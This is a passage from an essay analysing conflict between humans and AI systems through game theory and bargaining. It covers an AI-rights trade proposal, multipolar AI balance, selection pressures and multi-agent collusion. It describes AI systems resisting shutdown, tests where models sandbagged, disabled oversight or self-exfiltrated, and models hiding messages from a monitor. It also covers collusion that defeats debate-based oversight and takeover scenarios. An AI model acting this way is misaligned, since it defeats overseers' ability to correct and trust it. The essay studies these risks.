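If war broke out, the two sides might still prefer to limit it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too.

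The economist Thomas Schelling argued that states gain this confidence from focal points, boundaries that both sides recognise without discussing them. Examples include a coastline and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Focal points work best when they apply to both sides. One army spares the other's cities partly to protect its own, but AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, where an attack would kill many people.

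Goldstein may underestimate how much talking could help. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate in a game like this if coordination were their only problem, because they could communicate. AI systems trained on human writing would also know about the Geneva Conventions and the taboo on nuclear weapons. They might not benefit from these limits in the same way as people, but they could recognise them, and the sides could agree on other exchanges. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish "price lists" for acts of war. Each human city, for example, could correspond to a particular group of computers.

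Goldstein's other remedies follow from the causes of war he identifies. Better tests and a better understanding of how models work would reduce misjudgment. Capping the growth of AI abilities, especially growth through self-improvement, would slow the shift in power, which is the most serious problem, but companies and governments racing one another would have to accept the caps. He also suggests giving AI systems a place in democratic politics or a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. A territory would create a clear border, but it would also give the AI systems a base from which to grow stronger.

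### Why existing law might encourage a fight

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib develop another of these remedies, trade, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026). They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Companies already have these rights, and granting them doesn't require deciding whether a company is conscious. Their argument likewise depends only on how AI systems behave.

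Under existing law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. A company has good reason to replace a system that pursues unwanted goals, and the system has reason to resist, since it cannot achieve its goals once switched off. The decision to shut it down creates an externality, because the company gets most of the benefit while any retaliation might harm everyone else.

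Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. An "attack" by humans includes shutting an AI system down or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative, and the AI systems' payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

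Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other side does. Threatening to punish the AI systems would not deter them, because they already expect people to shut them down.

Humans could instead promise not to delete AI systems but keep making them work. This would succeed only if the systems got more than the 1,000 they get from mutual attack and humans kept more than the 3,000 they get from leaving the systems alone. If exploiting an obedient system yields 5,000, humans can give up 1,500 and keep 3,500. If it yields 3,999, no division satisfies both sides. The AI systems may also doubt that humans would keep such a promise, because humans would have to give something up every time they honoured it.

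### From one battle to many trades

Trade differs from such a promise because both sides gain. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer pays 3 for a product that is worth 6 to the buyer and 1 to the seller, so the buyer gains 3 and the seller gains 2. Without a contract, either could take the product or the money and give nothing in return, but a court that makes the cheat pay removes the incentive to cheat.

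Humans and AI systems could not rely on a single contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts. But courts could enforce billions of small contracts. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power, which it could use for its own goals. It would need the right to own property, so that it could keep the computing power, and the right to sue, so that nobody could simply threaten to destroy it.

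In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. War would end the trading, so both sides have a reason to avoid war.

Several findings about people support the idea that trade makes conflict less likely. In India, cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A review that Salib and Goldstein cite found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. However, countries may trade more because they already get on well, and votes are an indirect measure of the risk of war. The traders in these studies also could not copy themselves or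 expect to outgrow their partners within a few years, as AI systems might.

### Does repetition solve the problem?

Trade does not guarantee peace in the model. A side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Mutual attack and mutual trade are both Nash equilibria, so trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which distrust is the obstacle to peace. If a future of trade is worth 6,000 to a side, it should trade only if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to be peaceful. Larger gains from trade reduce the trust required, so if trade is worth 14,000, a probability above 10% is enough.

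The comparison with 5,000 also depends on what the winner does after the war. Salib and Goldstein assume that the gains from trade grow without limit but that the winner's prize is fixed. A winner could presumably use what it captured to produce more. If it could make 2 units alone in the time one trade takes, peace would be more profitable only after 5,000 trades, and if it could make 3, peace would never become more profitable. Peace can therefore be more profitable only if the AI systems gain more from working with people than they could from working alone with everything people own.

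Salib and Goldstein also treat later gains as equal to immediate ones. They suggest that discounting the future would usually just require more trades, but this is true only when the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, the total never exceeds 5,000, however long trading continues. A chance that trading will stop has the same effect. With one trade a day, this limit is a discount of about 20 percent a year, which most traders could stay within. With one trade a month, it is only about 0.7 percent. A large market with many transactions every day would therefore do more for peace than a few big contracts.

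Fearon argues that repeated interaction cannot secure peace when each side would most prefer to eliminate the other by surprise, because the eliminated side cannot retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's argument avoids this problem only if trade makes the other side more valuable as a partner than defeated.

### What people could still sell

People may soon have little to offer AI systems that the systems cannot make better. Salib and Goldstein reply that people might stay better at some physical tasks for a while, and could sell things they own. Once those advantages are gone, people could still have a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning that they would give up less to do those jobs than AI systems would.

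In one example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and can prepare her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty.

An AI system might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system with too few computer chips whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Any chip it uses to control a repair robot can't search for primes, so the system may prefer to pay people to maintain its computers. It could pay them with a vaccine formula that took it little effort to produce. This reasoning can hold no matter how intelligent the system becomes.

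It fails if the scarce resource is one that people also need. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a system short of electricity would have a strong reason to take over the power supply that keeps people alive and let them starve.

Comparative advantage also shows only that hiring people can be better than ignoring them, not that it is better than taking their land and power stations or that their wages would be enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein mention one way to make seizure less attractive, an automatic system that would destroy valuable resources if AI took over. Like the Soviet "dead hand", it could go off by accident.

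### Copies, money and control

An AI system can copy itself far more easily than people can raise children. If the copies share its goals, they may act as one party with rapidly growing power. Like other sudden shifts in power, this undermines a peaceful bargain between humans and AI systems, because it gives humans a reason to attack before there are too many copies.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves. They also oppose broad privacy rights, because these would let systems hide their growing abilities, which would make misjudgment more likely. These limits would be hard to enforce against a system that can earn money and rent computers, perhaps in a country with weaker rules.

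A common reply is that copying has costs for the AI system too. Each copy needs hardware and electricity, and copies that sell the same service compete with one another and drive down its price. Their goals may also drift apart as they gain different experiences. But this gives little protection if the copies keep the same goal, since none of them then needs to care which one earns the money. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with different designs, which might find it harder to unite against people. (A separate proposal relies on a balance among many AI systems.)

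Rights could also speed up the loss of control. An AI system could use its earnings to buy influence and hire people, and the computing power in Salib and Goldstein's vaccine example would itself make the system stronger. Fearon describes a similar problem from 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. But he finds that such a dispute leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would abruptly shift the balance of power. Computing power is easy to sell in small amounts, so people could in principle stop selling before the balance shifted too far.

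Rivalry between people makes it harder to limit how much computing power AI systems acquire, because if one company refuses to sell to an AI system, a competitor may agree to. People would probably need a common rule on how much computing power AI systems can own.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights also give people a new way to control AI systems, because a system with property and contracts has something to lose. A court could fine it for fraud or violence, whereas a system that expects to be deleted anyway has no reason to fear a court. They conclude that where rights would affect a system's behaviour at all, the expected effect is beneficial. However, the deterrent works only while people can enforce the law. It also does not address a peaceful loss of control, in which AI systems legally acquire most of the economy and then trade mainly with one another, as in Critch and Krueger's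 example of companies that run without people.

### Would AI systems have goals worth fighting for?

The theory assumes that AI systems keep the same goals long enough to plan a war or value years of future trade. In tests by Jensen and colleagues and by Chen, the language models were less consistent, often changing their answers or copying their group.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems are only beginning to pursue goals over time, but expect this to change because companies want agents that can carry out long projects. They also cite tests in which models learned that a system with different goals would replace them. Some of the models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy themselves to another computer. These tests show that a model can resist being replaced in a particular situation, but not that it keeps the same goal from one day to the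 next.

An AI system with no lasting goals has little reason to resist retraining, so it is less likely to start a planned war. But it also has little reason to protect its reputation or future income, so the promise of trade would do less to keep it peaceful. If a company replaces its models every few months, each model might care only about the time before its replacement.

The theory also treats humans and AI systems as two united sides. A government might support an AI system against a foreign rival, and a company might protect a profitable system that others wanted to shut down. Such alliances could prevent a war between humans and AI as a whole. They could also help an AI system survive until it was strong enough to do without its allies.

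### Coexistence in nature

Some writers draw a more hopeful conclusion from evolutionary biology. When powerful animals or groups have conflicting goals, they often end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young. The wolves seem to find rodents more easily near the monkeys, which may get protection from other predators in return. People could probably wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and almost everyone ignores plankton.

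According to this argument, greater intelligence need not make destruction more likely, because it also makes cooperation and avoidance easier. People do not hire ants to inspect narrow pipes, for example, partly because there is no way to explain the job to them. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so they could make trades that are impossible between most species.

These examples show that a large difference in power does not always lead to extermination, but they are a poor basis for estimating the odds because looking only at species that exist today leaves out many that did not survive their encounters with others. People have also destroyed many rainforest species without any hostility toward them, by using the land for something else. AI systems that needed large amounts of electricity and land might do the same to people. People can also shut down or retrain AI systems,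 which is one of the main reasons to expect a conflict, and bees have no such power over people.

Domestication also counts as coexistence in this argument, since a pet cat may live more comfortably than a wild one. People might be healthy and well fed in a world that AI systems ran for their own purposes. But if people could no longer change how that world worked, humanity would have lost control of its future without a war.

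## The proposal for many balanced AI systems instead of one

Some writers propose keeping several AI systems with different goals and roughly equal power, so that each limits what the others can do. Such systems might never unite against humanity. Catastrophe here means humanity losing control of its future, whether to one dominant system or to many acting together. The proposal treats rivalry as a safeguard, but in most formal models of racing, extra competitors usually add danger.

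### What a balance could prevent

A balance would give developers more than one chance to get alignment right. Supporters point out that safety researchers in 2015 had never seen anything like GPT-4, and would almost certainly have failed to align it without first practising on weaker models. Developers instead spent years correcting the faults of earlier models, and their methods now work reasonably well, though not perfectly. A balance would also let people turn to a competitor if one company abused its position.

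Systems of unrelated design could check one another's work. Suppose each of three systems misses a dangerous flaw in a piece of software 20 percent of the time. All three would miss it in only 0.8 percent of cases if their mistakes were independent, but in 20 percent if they always made the same mistakes. Leading models learn from much the same text, so the rate for real systems is probably somewhere between the two.

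seL4, the core of an operating system, is a working example of divided power in computer security. It gives each part of a computer only the permissions it needs, so an attacker who takes over one part cannot automatically reach the rest. Its designers proved this mathematically, and machines that used it withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. However, an engineer sets these permissions, and rival AI systems might have nobody above them to set theirs.

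A system that tried to dominate the others might also meet joint resistance. In strategy games about building empires, a player with more land grows faster and can usually overwhelm computer-controlled opponents. Human opponents anticipate this and form alliances against the leader. A system that could defeat any single rival might likewise lose to all of them together. Unfortunately, these games often end in permanent war between two equal alliances. But most of them reward only relative power, whereas real rivals can also gain by sharing resources.

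### How many aligned systems are enough?

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. (Goldstein also wrote the analysis of war between humans and AI.) If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population, because the aligned systems could defend human interests and people could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

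Their preference depends on how many aligned systems people need. The table compares one system with ten independent ones.

| Chance that each system is aligned | The only system is aligned | At least one of ten is aligned | At least six of ten are aligned | All ten are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.01% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 35% |

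Ten AI systems are safer than one, however reliable alignment methods are, if a single powerful aligned system is enough to protect people. If the aligned systems must outnumber the rest, ten are safer only when alignment methods are already fairly reliable. Ten are always more dangerous if a single misaligned system can destroy everyone.

The systems' chances of being aligned may not be independent. Developers who use similar methods will tend to succeed or fail together, so a world with exactly one aligned system in ten may be unlikely. If the ten are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of a good outcome is the same as with one. Systems from very different developers would be more independent, but a developer careless enough to build a misaligned system might also ignore the precautions that a balance requires.

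Even aligned systems could harm people by fighting each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AI systems. They acknowledge that if such wars were likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single system might be safer.

### Dangerous tools in more hands

A world with more powerful AI systems may have more people or systems that can make weapons of mass destruction. If each of them has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total yearly risk is 0.5 percent with five of them and 63 percent with a thousand.

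Supporters can reply that a balance needs only a handful of leading systems, and that defenders would have powerful AI too. But limiting the number of systems brings back some of the concentrated power that the proposal tries to avoid. Defence also works better against some threats than others. AI may repair a software flaw in minutes, but a vaccine against a new virus still takes time to manufacture and distribute. Even a large majority of well-behaved systems might not contain such a virus after its release.

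The owner of a monopoly might be more likely to misuse its power than any one of five rivals, because nobody could stop the owner. In this example, a monopoly is safer only if its yearly risk is below 0.5 percent.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Competition may gradually change the systems themselves. Natural selection does not require genes or reproduction, only three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ.
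- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differences in fitness: some variants spread more than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies build different systems, reuse code and data in new versions, and run more copies of the systems that sell well.

Selection could favour harmful behaviour even if nobody intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more ways to make money, so other companies may copy it. A system that a business cannot easily switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to replace. Writers who make this argument call such systems selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, not that they have selfish motives.

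A small advantage can be enough for ruthless AI systems to spread through a population of careful ones. If 1 percent of systems are ruthless, and companies make 10 percent more copies of them than of careful systems in each generation, the ruthless systems will make up half the population after about 48 generations. This takes 12 years if a generation lasts three months, but only 11 months if it lasts a week. If inspectors also find and shut down 10 percent of the ruthless systems in each generation, the ratio of ruthless to careful systems is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, each time, so the ruthless systems slowly become rarer.

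Selection need not favour AI systems that seek power, because people decide which systems to copy and, unlike random mutations, most changes to these systems are deliberate. Customers and regulators could reward honesty and obedience, but they can reward only what they can measure. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and allowed more pollution on the road. If developers keep the AI systems that pass safety tests, they may similarly end up with systems that are good at passing tests without being safe.

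The historical evidence for the argument is limited. Chess programs such as Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, but developers moved to neural networks, which perform better and are much harder to understand. This shows that competition can favour ability over transparency, but it does not show that competition makes AI systems seek power. A single dominant system would also be subject to some selection, because companies would have competed to build it and its copies or internal parts might later compete with one another.

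Selection can also produce cooperation, though perhaps not with people. In biology, it favours helping a relative when

r × b > c,

where r measures how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. If identical copies of an AI system count as fully related (r = 1), selection favours helping another copy whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. People and AI systems are not related in this sense, so r is about 0, and people would need to offer something in return.

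One proposed remedy is a coalition of people and AI systems that stops any member from seizing power. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that human groups have often restrained would-be tyrants in this way. The coalition works only if no member is stronger than all the others combined. The same ability to act together could also let the AI systems join forces against people.

### Deals that leave people out

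AI systems may be able to reach agreements that people could not, because two programs might inspect each other's code and confirm that each will keep its promise. They could even merge by jointly building a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. If two equally strong systems would each lose something by fighting, both would do better by merging. A world of many AI systems could then become, in effect, a world with one system, whose goals would be a compromise that people had no part in making.

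This kind of coordination is still mostly theoretical. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues note that agreements based on reading another program's code have not yet found practical uses. Today's models consist largely of billions of numbers that even their developers struggle to interpret. A system would also need to know that the code it inspected was the code its partner was running.

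Colonial history suggests that rivalry between strong powers does not reliably protect weaker ones. European states fought one another for centuries, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African ruler took part. Local leaders who allied with one European power against another often lost their independence anyway.

Siam (now Thailand) and Ethiopia were exceptions. Siam gave up territory but remained independent, partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies. Ethiopia obtained European weapons and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. Both countries benefited from European rivalry, but they also had capable governments and something to bargain with. These cases show that a balance between stronger powers can help protect a weaker party, but they don't show how often this happens.

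### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a group of AI systems can fail. One is miscoordination, in which systems have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. The researchers trained one model to follow American driving conventions, under which cars move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another to follow Indian conventions, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

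Conflict occurs when systems with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This definition covers overfishing as well as war. Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models share fisheries, pastures and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the shared resource in only 54 percent of cases.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually because it harms someone else. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competing stations. The algorithms had apparently learned to keep prices high without needing to be told to collude.

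AI systems might also collude in secret. Motwani and colleagues asked language models to hide messages in ordinary text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded in 26 percent of attempts and GPT-3.5 in 18 percent. The models did better when they shared knowledge that the overseer lacked. Because the researchers told the models to hide messages, the test doesn't show whether they would do so without being told.

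More capable systems should have less trouble with miscoordination, because they can communicate better and predict one another's actions. Conflict and collusion may get worse, since both can result from systems skilfully pursuing their own goals. Measures that reduce one failure can also increase another:

| Change | Likely benefit | Likely danger |
|---|---|---|
| Systems can communicate freely | They coordinate more easily | They can plan against people |
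| Systems have similar designs | They predict one another better | They fail together or collude |
| Systems can make binding commitments | They can settle disputes | They can make credible threats |
| Systems earn rewards for defeating one another | They have less reason to collude | They have more reason to fight |

In a prisoner's dilemma, an AI system facing a near-copy of itself may reason that the other will make the same choice. It then does best to cooperate, because mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual betrayal. This reasoning would prevent some conflicts, but it could also lead a system not to report a near-copy's misconduct when it is supposed to.

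Commitments can be dangerous even when nobody intends harm. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Promises and threats are more convincing when nobody can override the system that carries them out, but then nobody can correct such a mistake.

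Several methods for making AI safe depend on systems not cooperating with each other. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. The method works only if each system exposes the other's errors. Developers could make collusion less likely by using systems of unrelated design, but Hammond and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested how well such methods withstand it.

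Calls for AI systems to cooperate are incomplete unless they specify who should cooperate and who might be harmed by it. If two systems settle a dispute peacefully by dividing up the electricity that people need, they have avoided a conflict but also colluded. The same applies to human groups, since companies may protect the public by agreeing on safety tests but exploit it by fixing prices.

### Would one system dominate anyway?

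The proposal is of little use if one system will inevitably defeat the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how likely this is. In their simplest model, the first powerful AI system tries to disable the second before the second can defend itself. The second system is permanently disabled if an attack succeeds and permanently safe once it completes its defence.

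Let A be the time needed to prepare an attack, D the time needed to prepare a defence, and L the second system's lag behind the first. Both systems take equally long to develop, so that time cancels out. The leader is ready to attack after time A, and its rival is safe after time L + D. The leader therefore dominates if

A < L + D.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15. The second system is safe on day 18, so both survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for some uncertainty in these figures and put the chance of domination at about 0.3 percent. With the same uncertainty, a lag of 27 days would raise the chance to 50 percent. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes only 6, domination is almost certain.

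They lean towards thinking that the leader has the advantage, because attacks may be quicker to prepare than defences and the lag may be longer than the time needed to prepare either. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, might put the chance of domination at 92 percent or more. However, the model favours the attacker because it leaves out alliances and assumes that one attack can permanently disable a rival.

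Other writers expect several systems to survive because most routes to dominance are slow. Hacking a rival laboratory and corrupting its models might take days or weeks, but winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would probably take longer than rivals need to catch up. A three-month lag, like the recent one between the best Chinese and American public models, would be decisive if hacking were enough to disable a competitor, but much less so if the leader needed political or economic control.

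A leader that could attack might still decide against it. Suppose it values sole control at 1, living with its rivals at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0.4. It then attacks if its chance of success is above 17 percent. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to 0, the chance must be above 50 percent. More rivals also make success less likely. A leader with a 90 percent chance of defeating each of ten independent rivals has only a 35 percent chance of defeating all of them. That is enough to justify an attack if a failed one is worth 0.4, but not if retaliation would reduce its value to 0.

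Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a system is also less likely to attack if it does not know whether it is ahead. This seems to conflict with the case for openness between rivals. They explain that openness prevents wars mainly by helping the two sides reach a bargain, and their model assumes that AI systems cannot bargain. Secrecy might therefore discourage an attack but make agreements harder to reach.

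A shorter lag helps to prevent domination, but it can also reduce safety. In the 2013 racing model, when everyone knows everyone's capabilities, halving the leader's advantage also halves its level of safety. A close race could therefore produce several surviving systems, each more likely to be misaligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that starting more AI projects would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems at all, or to find and disable dangerous ones. They doubt that more projects would make people safer overall.

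### What would keep the balance

The systems would have to stay roughly equal in power. A leading system whose power doubles every month can outgrow an alliance whose power doubles every year, however strong the alliance is at first. If progress slows as systems become more capable, the others have time to catch up. An alliance also has to act before the leader becomes too strong, but each member may prefer to let the others take the risk.

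The proposal would require defence to be at least as easy as attack. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some of them at random. If each finds one, the attacker's flaw is still open 99 percent of the time. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25 usable flaws, because the defender has repaired the other half. If each finds 99, the attacker has about one. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Powerful AI would favour defence only if it could find and repair nearly every flaw in time. This reasoning does not apply to biological weapons.

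Strong defences that protect people from a misaligned system also protect that system from aligned ones. A balance could therefore leave dangerous systems in place indefinitely, contained but still looking for an opportunity.

People would also need enough power of their own. Suppose two AI systems each have 45 percent of the power, people have the remaining 10 percent, and each side's chance of winning a fight is proportional to its power. By joining one system, people raise its chance of defeating the other from 50 to 55 percent, so both systems have some reason to treat them well. But the two systems could also join forces against people, with a 90 percent chance of success. If people have only 1 percent of the power, their support raises an ally's chance to just 50.5 percent, so neither system has much reason to want it.

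Most of the power in a world of many balanced AI systems would come from AI, so people could keep a significant share only by controlling some of the strongest systems. Developers would still have to solve alignment for those systems, even if the balance protected people from mistakes in the others.
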